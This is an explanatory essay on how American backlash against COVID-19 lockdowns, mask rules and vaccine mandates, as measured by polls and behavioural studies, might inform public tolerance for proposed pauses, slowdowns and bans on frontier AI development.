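# Backlash against COVID-19 restrictions and public tolerance for precautionary AI policy

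## What counts as a backlash, and what an AI pause would restrict

After COVID-19 spread across the world in early 2020, governments closed schools and businesses, told people to stay at home, required masks and later, in many places, required vaccination. They acted largely on the advice of public health experts, and much of the public went along at first. In several countries, including the United States, resentment of the rules then grew into organized opposition, which politicians on one side took up. By late 2026 some researchers, legislators and company heads were asking governments to take another costly precaution by slowing or halting the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems until there is good reason to think people can control them. It is unclear whether the public would come to resent such a halt as many people came to resent lockdowns, or whether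 the polarization left by the pandemic makes AI rules easier or harder to keep in place.

Lockdowns and AI pauses are both precautionary measures, which are restrictions that a government imposes before anyone has proved the harm they guard against, or before that harm has fully occurred. People feel the restrictions at once, while the benefit, if there is one, is harm that does not happen.

### What makes opposition a backlash

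A backlash is organized opposition that a policy provokes and that tries to reverse the policy or punish the people who made it. The fullest account of how this happens in the United States is *Countermobilization* (2023), by Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022), Patashnik defines the term a little more loosely, saying that a policy backlash occurs when a change or attempted change in policy "produces widely noticed resistance". This definition includes voter revolts, spontaneous protests and campaigns led by politicians, and his examples range from trade agreements to the COVID-19 restrictions that governors and health agencies issued. Because the definition covers attempted changes, a proposed AI policy can set off a backlash before it becomes law.

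A policy can be unpopular without provoking a backlash. Patashnik counts the anger at the Wall Street bailouts of the Great Recession as a backlash. The earlier bailout of failed savings and loan institutions was not popular either, but according to SoRelle's (2025) review of his book *Countermobilization*, he lists it among the policies that set off no countermobilization.

Non-compliance is also distinct from backlash. In the 1970s a federal rule required new cars to have an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. Drivers who quietly disconnected the device were disobeying the rule, while consumers who campaigned against the mandate were part of a backlash, though some of them may have worn their seatbelts.

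Ordinary partisan disagreement, even when fierce, can end once a law passes. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, had conservative opponents before it passed in 1965, but Patashnik notes that conservatives did not try to repeal it or challenge its constitutionality afterwards. By contrast, opponents of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 (ACA), President Obama's health insurance law, attacked it for ten years after it passed.

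Many policies hurt someone without provoking much of a backlash. Patashnik argues that a backlash needs a motive, the means to act on it and a political opportunity, and he used the Affordable Care Act as his example in an interview for Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024). The motive came from coercion, since the law required people to buy insurance or pay a tax penalty, and from visible losses, since some existing plans fell short of its standards and disappeared. Doctors, hospitals and older voters had the means because they were already organized. The opportunity came from Republican leaders, who saw an advantage in amplifying the complaints. A backlash can hurt the politicians behind a policy and still leave most of the policy in place. This one helped Republicans gain more than 60 House seats in 2010. They got rid of several of the provisions they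 disliked most, but they never managed to repeal the law, and their attempts provoked a backlash of their own.

Partisan polarization, a widening gap between supporters of rival parties in their views on a question, bears on the third condition. Patashnik is mostly concerned with politicians. When the parties are far apart and elections are close, leaders have good reason to rally supporters against the other side's newest policy. He thinks backlash politics has surged recently, and he lists polarization first among the causes, ahead of cultural change and the growth of the federal government. His evidence is a set of 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that use the word "backlash". The count peaks in 1964, at 171 articles, and 1966, at 131, when the subject was nearly always civil rights. It rises again to 98 in 2016 and 102 in 2017, by which time the articles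 also concerned health care, trade, immigration and many other subjects. As he acknowledges, this is a rough indicator. It measures one newspaper's use of a word, and words go in and out of fashion, so the spread across subjects is probably better evidence than the totals.

Most of the backlashes in those articles were conservative. In the interview, Patashnik attributes this to the fact that most attempts to change policy come from the left and expand what government does, so the people they upset tend to be on the right. He does not think backlash is inherently left-wing or right-wing, and he notes that the left is increasingly mobilizing against conservative changes in areas such as abortion.

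Other scholars define backlash more narrowly. Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, require that a movement aim to return to an earlier social condition, use extraordinary goals or tactics, and reach mainstream public debate. SoRelle worries that Patashnik's definition includes ordinary politics, since people who bear the concentrated costs of a policy usually organize against it. She doubts that interest groups defending their resources against a proposed policy should count as a backlash, and suggests reserving the term for cases in which a group feels it is losing status.

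Her objection has some force for AI. If a pause passed and only AI companies and their investors fought it, that would technically meet the broad definition, but it would look more like ordinary lobbying than the reaction to lockdowns. The pandemic backlash was politically dangerous because so many of the people in it had no business interest to defend. The comparison therefore depends on whether opposition to a pause would spread beyond the industry.

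### Adopting a measure and keeping it

People can favor a measure when a government proposes it and turn against it once it burdens them. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that policy analysts who consider politics at all usually ask only whether a proposal can pass. They rarely ask whether the policy, once adopted, will create a constituency that defends it or erode its own support.

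The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 is a standard illustration. Congress extended the program's benefits and charged older people for the extension. Premiums were due immediately, but the benefits were to come later. *Sustaining Health Care Reform*, from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, recounts that the people the law was meant to help protested against it and that Congress repealed it 16 months after passing it. Those protesters at least had a definite benefit to look forward to. A precautionary measure offers less, because the people it saves from harm usually have no way of knowing that it did.

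Even very high support for adopting a measure, as recorded in polls, is weak evidence that people will support keeping it after months of closed schools or, in the case of AI, after delayed products and lost investment. For most of the AI measures now under discussion, the only evidence is of support for adoption, because no government has yet imposed them.

### What the AI proposals would restrict

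Nearly all the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in law, so bills tend to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, the process by which a model learns from data. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, applies to systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Other bills use a monetary threshold. Few companies can afford to train a model on this scale, so such rules directly bind only a small number of firms.

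An AI pause is a halt, for a set time or until a condition is met, to training or releasing models above some level of capability. A slowdown is any measure that reduces the pace of development without stopping it. People often confuse the two in public debate, though someone who backs one may reject the other. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In the same passage he argued for slowing down. He proposed, among other measures, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least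 six weeks. Customers would notice little from either step except the later release of future models.

**Reporting and audit duties** are the lightest measures. Developers must assess the risks of their models, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes slightly further. It would require developers to enter their systems in a federal testing program before release and hand over code, training data or other material on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. Nothing in the text makes release depend on passing the tests. The direct burden falls on the developers.

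The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is stricter than the other bills in this group. It would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order the system slowed or shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds exempt small firms, but they also mean that an order would affect the services with the most paying customers, who would lose something they already use.

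**Approval before release** means a developer needs a government's permission to put a new model on the market. Amodei's version would let authorities block a model that independent testing finds unsafe. This would restrict developers directly, while their customers would keep their current models and wait longer for new ones. The Trump administration rejects the idea. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

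**Limits on computing facilities** restrict the supply of machines that AI runs on. A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approving or building large computing facilities. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop companies from building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The halt has no fixed end date and would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, require federal review of AI products before release, protect consumers from higher electricity bills and let affected communities veto new sites.

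Existing data centers could keep running, so people would not lose the AI services they use. The direct burden would fall on the companies that own and build the centers, and on construction workers and landowners who expected to profit from them. The bill would also restrict chip exporters by barring sales for AI use to countries without comparable laws. This group is wider than the handful of developers covered by testing rules, and many of its members play no part in designing AI.

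**A timed pause** stops the training itself. The best-known proposal is the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" of March 2023, which the moratorium bill quotes in its findings. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The pause would have restricted the few organizations able to train such systems, but not people using GPT-4.

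The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets no end date for its pause, which would last until a new federal department is fully staffed and has its safety rules in place. The Standard reports that the House version starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal figure, and that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Apparently, products already on sale would stay available but could not be changed. Businesses that adapt large models for their own purposes might also be covered, which would extend the direct restriction well beyond the AI industry.

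**A ban until safety is shown** is the heaviest measure. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, have joined others in calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that broadly surpasses human abilities) until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". The Sanders-Casar bill would make the ban permanent. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

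The ban applies to any person or entity, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists acquiring such a system as a forbidden act, along with developing or distributing it. Nobody sells such a system yet, so in practice the ban takes nothing from the public. But the boundary is vague. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when a model's improvements across many abilities had gone too far, and a strict regulator might set the limit low enough to ban a product people already relied on.

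None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. Sanders has said he will revive his when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the White House may not welcome any bill they pass, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### Two expectations

Some people expect the public to treat an AI pause as another lockdown. They think the government would be making the same kind of demand. Experts warn of a disaster that most people cannot see, officials restrict something valuable because of the warning, and the same experts judge when the restriction can end. On this view, support may be broad at first. Then projects are canceled, growth slows or another country makes a medical advance first, while the disaster does not happen, and a party leader tells supporters that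 the pause was an overreach. A wealthy industry would be willing to fund the campaign against the pause, and people who already feel that experts misled them in 2020 would be receptive to it.

Others expect a pause to burden too few people to provoke a backlash. Lockdowns affected nearly every household because they closed schools, churches and workplaces, and made it a crime to break the rules on funerals. A pause on training frontier models would restrict a few very rich companies. Everyone else could still go to work and use the same AI systems as before. They would miss out on better versions, but people seldom protest over a product that does not exist yet. On this view, the companies would certainly object but would struggle to win public support.

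## American stay-at-home orders and masks in 2020

Both expectations depend on some explanation of how Americans turned against the lockdowns, but in March 2020 very few had. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, and most states had stay-at-home orders by the end of the month. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* describes broad public agreement at this stage on closing schools, canceling large events and restricting international travel. Alec Tyson of the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, recalled that for the first few weeks most Americans thought public health officials were doing a good or excellent job (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

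### From shared emergency to party question

The president's messages were inconsistent from the start. In January his administration compared the virus to seasonal flu and claimed to have it under control. In mid-March he asked Americans to stay home for 15 days, but about a week later he talked about reopening the country by Easter, over the objections of health experts. He then extended the guidance to the end of April. His supporters could have found reasons for either caution or impatience in what he said.

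The first large protest against the orders took place in Michigan. On April 9 Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, extended her stay-at-home order and tightened it, barring most travel between homes and making large stores close their garden and paint sections. On April 15 the Michigan Conservative Coalition brought thousands of people to Lansing, most in cars, to jam the streets around the state capitol. Protesters in other states soon held similar events. On April 17 Trump tweeted "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!" and posted the same demand for Minnesota and Virginia, which also had Democratic governors. The day before, his own administration had published guidelines for states to reopen in phases. On April 30 protesters, some carrying rifles, entered the Michigan capitol.

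These protests were a backlash in the full sense, since the orders provoked them and the protesters wanted the orders lifted. They also met all of Patashnik's conditions for a backlash. Business closures and confinement gave people a motive, existing conservative groups could mobilize them at short notice, and the president was willing to take their side. The protesters did not have majority support. In Pew's polls in April and early May, about two thirds of adults were more worried that states would lift restrictions too soon than that they would wait too long, though Republicans were split roughly evenly.

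Federal health officials at first advised most people not to wear masks, then reversed that advice on April 3. Trump announced the new recommendation and said in the same briefing that he would probably not follow it. He first wore a mask in front of news cameras on July 11. In June, Pew found that 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said they wore a mask in stores all or most of the time. By August the figures were 92% and 76%, so the gap had narrowed even as masks were becoming a sign of party loyalty. Cases had surged over the summer, and many stores and states had begun to require masks, including Texas, whose Republican governor issued an order on July 2. People can evidently resent a rule, and vote for politicians who attack it, while mostly following it.

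### What leaders told their supporters

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or trusted commentator that shows supporters which position their side holds. Most people follow politics only loosely and cannot judge the evidence on a new virus, so they adopt the position of someone they trust. Their opinions therefore move in the same direction when leaders agree and diverge along party lines when leaders disagree. According to the theory, as Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) summarize it in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, opinion on prominent issues tends to polarize unless political elites agree.

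American leaders disagreed early. In *Elusive consensus*, Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) measured polarization in pandemic tweets by members of Congress, based on how well a statistical model could identify a member's party from a tweet's words and date alone. The model could tell the parties apart. Democrats wrote more about public health, while Republicans wrote more about China and business. In *Meaningful messaging*, Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021) also found clear partisan differences in the emotional tone of members' posts.

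According to *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis*, political leaders had polarized well before the national emergency, when the virus was not yet a prominent threat to most Americans. This timing matters because politicians sometimes follow their voters. People who formed a view that early had little information beyond what their own side was saying, and they may have interpreted later news to fit that view.

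### How far apart the parties were

*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) provides the best early measurement of how Democrats and Republicans differed. On March 20–23, 2020, as the first lockdowns were beginning, the polling firm YouGov asked 3,000 adults 38 questions about what they were doing, how worried they were and which policies they wanted. The researchers compared Democrats with Republicans of similar age, sex, race, marital status, income and education, in the same state and in similarly urban or rural counties.

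Democrats were more likely to report nearly every precaution. The table compares the adjusted party gap for five behaviors, in percentage points, with the gap between people with family incomes of $150,000 and $50,000.

| Behavior, March 20–23, 2020 | All respondents | Democrats minus Republicans | $150,000 minus $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17.3 | 7.8 |
| Self-quarantined | 36% | 11.8 | 2.4 |
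| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Washed hands more | 86% | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6.3 | 14.9 |

The income gap is larger only for travel plans, and that is also the only income gap in the table that is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a separate test, the researchers used an algorithm to select the most useful predictors of each answer from 87 candidates. It selected being a Democrat for 31 of the 38 questions and having only a high school education, the next most common predictor, for 17.

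Gadarian and colleagues conclude that the divide was entrenched from the earliest days of the pandemic. This is compatible with the evidence of early agreement, because the parties at first differed in degree. If 77% of people were avoiding gatherings and the parties differed by about 12 points, most people in both parties were avoiding them. Many Republicans came to oppose the measures outright only later. In self-reports, Democrats may also have exaggerated their caution and Republicans their indifference.

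Phone-location data avoid that weakness. In *Polarization and Public Health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) used location signals from about 45 million devices to count visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other public places from late January to early May 2020. They compared counties by Trump's 2016 vote share, adjusting for state policy, local stay-at-home orders, cases, deaths, population density, income, occupations and weather. The figures here come from the June 2020 working paper, which was later published in the *Journal of Public Economics*.

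In the week of April 12, when Americans went out least, a county where Trump had won 81% of the vote had 14.0% more visits than an otherwise similar county where he had won 41%. No comparable gap appeared in the same months of 2019. But people in heavily Republican counties were staying home too, only slightly less. Visits nationally were down by 63%, and the party gap equaled only 8.3% of that fall. By the week of May 3 that share had risen to 16.3%, mostly because people everywhere had begun to go out again.

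The researchers also surveyed 2,000 adults in early April. Strong Democrats said they had cut their contact with other people by 72%, and strong Republicans by 68%. Strong Democrats predicted on average that the country would confirm about 231,000 new cases that month, and strong Republicans predicted about 174,000. The actual number was about 902,000. Some respondents could win money for an accurate prediction. In earlier research, such payments had often made partisans answer more alike, but they did not shrink the gap here, so the two sides probably did believe different things about the danger.

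Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, used phone location data and 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021 and found that Democrats and Republicans did not converge, even among people at heightened risk of dying from the virus. *Conservative Media Use and COVID-19 Related Behavior* reviews research that found that Republican governors were slower to announce distancing rules and that counties that had voted for Trump were less likely to follow stay-at-home orders, increasingly so over time.

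### What the orders cost, and why they took the blame

Protesters blamed the orders for wrecking the economy. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) tests that claim most directly. Goolsbee and Syverson, two economists at the University of Chicago, used phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. Neighboring counties often imposed orders at different times or not at all, so they could compare similar businesses in the same local economy with and without an order. If orders were keeping customers away, the businesses under an order should have lost many more visits than those across the county line.

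Goolsbee and Syverson report that consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points overall and that legal restrictions explain 7 of those points, or about 12% of the fall. Most of the rest seems to have been voluntary. Visits began to drop before stay-at-home orders took effect and fell further where more people were dying, and customers shifted from busy stores to quieter ones in the same industry. According to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, activity fell by 8% when the orders came in and rose by only about 5% when governments repealed them.

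Other American studies have had similar results. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* describes one that found no statistically significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools by a given date and states that had not. International evidence is more mixed. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, examined economic growth in 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. The death rate was important in some of their models, while the strictness of the lockdown mattered more in others. However, countries with stricter rules tended to catch up in the following quarter.

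The estimate is also limited because it relies on foot traffic, which, as the two economists concede, is a poor measure of activity in factories. Nor does it measure losses such as a missed funeral or a child's lost year of school. These were a large part of what people resented, and governments often imposed them directly. An order in one county may also have frightened people in the next, an effect that a comparison across the boundary would miss. The 7-point figure is therefore best read as the extra loss of customers that a local order caused, and the full burden of the restrictions was surely larger.

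Even so, people blamed the orders for much more than they caused, partly because of timing. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research institute at the University of Chicago, points out that consumer spending fell at roughly the same time as the orders arrived, which led to fierce debates over reopening that assumed the orders were keeping customers at home. The owner of an empty restaurant could not tell how many customers would have stayed away anyway for fear of infection. But she could see the order that closed her dining room, knew which governor had signed it, and could campaign for its repeal.

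Cost incidence, meaning who bears a policy's costs, how soon and how visibly, also helps to explain the anger. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the orders had a modest effect on total visits but significantly shifted customers from "nonessential" to "essential" businesses, and from restaurants and bars to grocery stores. A gym owner could see the supermarket across the street stay open and busy while she lost business because of the government's decision about which businesses were essential.

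An AI pause could attract blame in a similar way. If investment in AI fell during a pause because investors had already begun to doubt its returns, opponents could still easily blame the pause, because it would have a specific date and identifiable people responsible for it.

### Were the lockdowns unpopular?

Many Americans hated the lockdowns, but none of the national polls described here found a majority saying the restrictions had gone too far. At first, most Republicans and most Democrats approved of the new limits on gatherings and nonessential businesses. Two surveys of about 2,000 Pennsylvanians each, reported in *Partisan polarization and resistance to elite messages*, found partisan differences on several coronavirus policies in April 2020 and larger ones in May and June. Nationally, Republicans grew steadily more critical. Still, a majority of Americans in a September 2021 Pew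 report said the public health benefits of the restrictions had been worth the costs, although many also saw drawbacks.

*5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 9,593 adults from October 2024. Asked about restrictions on public activity in their own area, 44% said there had been about the right amount, 38% said there should have been fewer and 18% said there should have been more. Among Republicans, 62% said there should have been fewer, compared with 15% of Democrats, while about a quarter of Democrats said there should have been more. 55% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats said schools in their area had stayed closed for too long.

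The restrictions were unpopular with Republicans and remained fairly popular with Democrats. But people in different states were judging different policies. A Republican in a strict state and one in a state that reopened in May could both ask for fewer restrictions and mean quite different things.

Americans give more favorable answers when asked about particular measures. In a YouGov poll five years after the outbreak, 71% said it had been right to require working from home where possible, 70% said the same of social distancing, and 68% said so of wearing masks indoors in public. Many people who think their area had too many restrictions overall seem to approve of several of them individually.

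Voters as a whole also show little sign of still punishing the party they associate with lockdowns. A columnist at The Argument, an online magazine, commissioned a poll expecting to show that COVID had done lasting damage to the Democrats' image. More people disapproved than approved of how each party had handled the pandemic, but the margin was 6 points for Democrats and 23 for Republicans. The lasting effect was mainly among Republicans, a majority of whom came to regard the restrictions as a mistake. This made the subject dangerous for any Republican politician who had supported them. That view of the restrictions also carried over into later fights about vaccine mandates and the powers of health officials.

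### Why the parties split

Local infection levels explain part of the raw difference between the parties. The virus hit dense, Democratic areas first, so Democrats may simply have been responding to a danger they could see. Allcott and colleagues found that the gap in visits shrank once they adjusted for local health and economic conditions, but it remained substantial. In the March survey, county case and death counts were not correlated with any of the 38 answers. Severe local outbreaks do, however, appear to have weakened the influence of party feeling. Druckman, Klar and colleagues, in *Affective polarization, local contexts and public opinion in America* (2021), surveyed the same people before the pandemic and after it began. People's earlier hostility toward the other party was strongly associated with their later attitudes to the virus and the precautions they took, but the association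 was weaker in places with severe outbreaks.

The evidence is weak for a second explanation, that Republicans opposed the orders mainly because they lost more from them. They may have been more likely to own a small business or to have a job that can't be done from home. But *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that among 6,383 adults, party predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did. In Pew's 2024 survey, 69% of Republicans said the pandemic had taken at least a minor toll on them, compared with 80% of Democrats, even though Republicans wanted fewer restrictions. Economic loss also cannot explain the fight over masks, which cost almost nothing.

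Ideology is a more serious alternative explanation for the partisan split. Conservatives tend to distrust government intervention, and lockdowns are among the most intrusive measures a government takes in peacetime. In a 2022 Pew survey, more Republicans than Democrats thought the pandemic response had put too little weight on personal freedom to choose and on helping businesses. But in March 2020, Republicans were much more supportive than Democrats of limits on international travel, and the parties did not differ on limiting travel within the country. Gadarian and colleagues also point out that Republicans were the more worried party during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, under President Obama. They therefore doubt that a fixed attitude to public health explains the split. However, their article also includes a counterexample from the swine flu pandemic, when Obama was also president and Republicans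 were less likely to get vaccinated, particularly if they paid close attention to right-wing media.

Cues from leaders and commentators fit the pattern best, though none of these studies proves that they caused it. In the March survey, the party gap remained after adjusting for right-wing news consumption. In the April survey by Allcott and colleagues, the gap in distancing disappeared after adjusting for people's news sources together with their beliefs about whether distancing worked. Neither result shows whether news coverage caused the gap, because people choose news that suits their politics. Two studies that Allcott and colleagues cite provide better evidence. In both, people who saw less alarming coverage for nearly random reasons distanced less.

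Ideology probably determined which cues people accepted easily. Many of the Republican president's supporters already wanted to reopen when he called for it, and he might have persuaded fewer of them by calling for stricter lockdowns. But Republican opinion of the restrictions changed between March and May even though conservative values did not. Initial support from both parties for an AI pause would therefore be a poor guide to how long that support would last if a president or party leader later turned against the pause.

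## Vaccine mandates in 2021 and 2022

When COVID-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, nearly every Western government urged people to get vaccinated but did not penalize those who declined. By mid-2021, rich countries had enough doses for every adult, but many adults were still unvaccinated and the more contagious Delta variant was spreading. Some governments then began to require a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test to enter restaurants, trains and gyms. Others required vaccination for health workers or public employees, who could lose their jobs if they refused. Austria went furthest and required vaccination for all adults.

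Unlike a lockdown, a vaccine mandate requires nothing new of most people, because they have already had the injection. It burdens those who have declined the vaccine by requiring them to accept a medical treatment they cannot reverse. This gives a minority a strong reason to organize, even where most voters approve of the mandate.

In the United States, that minority leaned Republican, and the party's leaders moved toward its position. *The shifting impact and response to COVID-19 in Florida* reports that Governor Ron DeSantis promoted the vaccines at numerous events from December 2020 to March 2021. After President Biden began campaigning for vaccination in April 2021, DeSantis and other Republican governors promoted the vaccines less or stopped.

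### Control aversion

Control aversion is a fall in willingness to do something once it becomes compulsory. Some of the most detailed evidence from the pandemic comes from Germany, where Katrin Schmelz, an economist at the University of Konstanz, surveyed 4,799 people in the spring of 2020. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz 2020) covers five measures: a contact-tracing app, vaccination, limits on contacts, limits on travel, and masks. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they would agree to each measure themselves if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and then if the government made it compulsory and checked. Schmelz asked about agreement because people may obey a rule they resent.

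Compulsion did not raise average agreement with any of the five measures, even though people are often more willing to cooperate when they expect others to do the same. Agreement fell most for the app. If it was voluntary, 36% fully agreed to use it, compared with 18% if it was compulsory, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 22% to 41%. Agreement also fell for vaccination and for limits on contacts, but it barely changed for masks and travel.

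These averages combine people who reacted in opposite ways. Depending on the measure, 25% to 40% of respondents were less willing when it was compulsory, 12% to 28% were more willing, and about half gave the same answer both times. Only 7% were less willing on all five measures.

People who trusted the government less, both in general and to tell the truth about the virus, were much more control-averse. Respondents who thought that most people can be trusted also objected more to compulsion, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the government did not trust its citizens. People who had grown up in communist East Germany objected less than West Germans.

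Schmelz and Bowles (2021) followed up with the same people in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, comparing the answers of 2,653 Germans in the spring and autumn of 2020. The share who fully agreed to get vaccinated if it were compulsory fell from 44% to 28%, even though daily infections had risen about 15-fold. Support for voluntary vaccination stayed at about two thirds, so people had not turned against the vaccine itself.

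The fall was steepest among people who had lost trust in public institutions. The comparison follows the same people over time, so this pattern can't be explained by some people having a distrustful temperament that also makes them dislike vaccines. But average trust stayed high over these months, so lost trust can explain only part of the fall.

The two researchers also modeled how a mandate might affect vaccination over time. In each period, people see how many others have been vaccinated, and the more there are, the more of the unvaccinated want the vaccine. A neighbor who chose the vaccine is better evidence that it is safe than one who had no choice. In the model, compulsion therefore lowers the number of willing people at every stage and weakens the tendency to follow others. A mandate hinders vaccination if enough people would volunteer to reach the target, but if voluntary vaccination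 would stall below the target, the government has to enforce vaccination to reach it.

Schmelz and Bowles ran a third survey round in May 2021, which showed how settled the opposition was. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (2022) reports that only 3.3% of the 2,018 people who answered all three surveys opposed voluntary vaccination every time, while 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three quarters of that 16.5% had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one round, and an early mandate might have hardened their opposition.

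A later mandate would probably have done less damage. By late July 2021, about 73% of German adults had received a dose. Based on the answers people gave in May, a mandate then would have turned slightly more of the undecided against vaccination than in favor of it, and left about half undecided. Age, education and other background characteristics explained only 3% of the difference between consistent opponents of compulsory vaccination and everyone else. Adding beliefs and attitudes, such as trust in institutions and the belief that a mandate restricts freedom, raised that to 48%.

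These answers all concern a hypothetical mandate, because Germany kept vaccination voluntary for the general public throughout the surveys. The reaction is also not universal, since people in some American experiments were more inclined to get vaccinated when they imagined a requirement than a free choice.

People also feel control aversion when they themselves are told what to do, so an AI pause that applied only to developers would give most people little reason to feel it. A rule that applied to users would be more likely to provoke it.

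### Whether mandates raised vaccination

Vaccination rose in several countries after they introduced mandates, whereas it would have fallen if control aversion had governed what people did. Karaivanov and colleagues, in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2022), found gains in Canada, France, Italy and Germany after governments required proof of vaccination to enter public places. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a review of such studies, reports gains in the same four countries. In France and Italy, vaccination began to rise about 20 days before the certificates took effect, as people prepared for them, and the effect lasted for up to 40 days afterwards.

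The American results are less encouraging for supporters of mandates. Rains and Richards (2024) studied 19 states that had imposed mandates on particular groups, such as state employees. They compared weekly vaccination rates in the two months before and after each mandate began and found no significant change, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*. Compared with 22 states that had banned vaccine requirements, the mandate states appeared to have lower uptake of COVID boosters, and lower uptake of flu vaccine among both adults and children.

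Two narrower American studies had different results. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* measured vaccination only among workers covered by the mandates and found an increase. Pharmacy Times' *US vaccine mandates during COVID-19 did not raise vaccination rates* describes a study that found no consistent increase in first doses in nine cities that required vaccination in indoor venues.

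| Place | Who had to comply | Estimated change in vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| France | People entering many public venues | +8 to 13 percentage points |
| Italy | People entering many public venues | +9.7 to 12 points |
| Germany | People entering many public venues | +4.7 to 6.2 points |
| Canada | People entering many public venues | +6.1 points on average in the six provinces, out of ten, with a significant gain |
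| 16 US jurisdictions | Health workers | +2.9 to 6.0 points among health workers |
| 19 US states | Particular groups, such as state employees | No significant change in the state as a whole |
| Nine US cities | People entering indoor venues | No consistent gain |

Much of the difference is probably due to who had to comply. French adults needed a certificate to eat in a restaurant, whatever their job, while an American state mandate typically covered a small part of the workforce. A mandate that raised vaccination by 6 points among a tenth of a state's adults would raise the statewide rate by only 0.6 points, and Rains and Richards acknowledged that they had too little data to detect small effects. They also compared vaccination before and after the date each mandate began. If American workers got vaccinated ahead of the deadline, as people did in France and Italy, some of the gain would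 have fallen in the "before" period.

The effect of a mandate also depended on where and when it was introduced. American states and cities with mandates tended to have high vaccination rates already, so the people still unvaccinated were the hardest to persuade. In the nine cities, a person who objected could often eat in a suburb with no such rule, while national certificates were harder to avoid.

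The finding about boosters and flu vaccine is much weaker. Rains and Richards adjusted for each state's COVID vaccination rate when they compared the two groups of states. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, argues that this adjustment created the result. If a state with a mandate and a state with a ban have the same COVID vaccination rate, and the mandate pushed some reluctant people to get vaccinated, then residents of the mandate state were less keen on vaccines to begin with. They would get fewer flu vaccinations for that reason alone, but the difference would look like an effect of the mandate. When Fitzgerald reran the analysis without the adjustment, the result reversed, and uptake of boosters and flu vaccine was higher in the mandate states. He does not claim that mandates caused this, since the states differ in many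 other ways. His criticism does not apply to the finding of no change in COVID vaccination.

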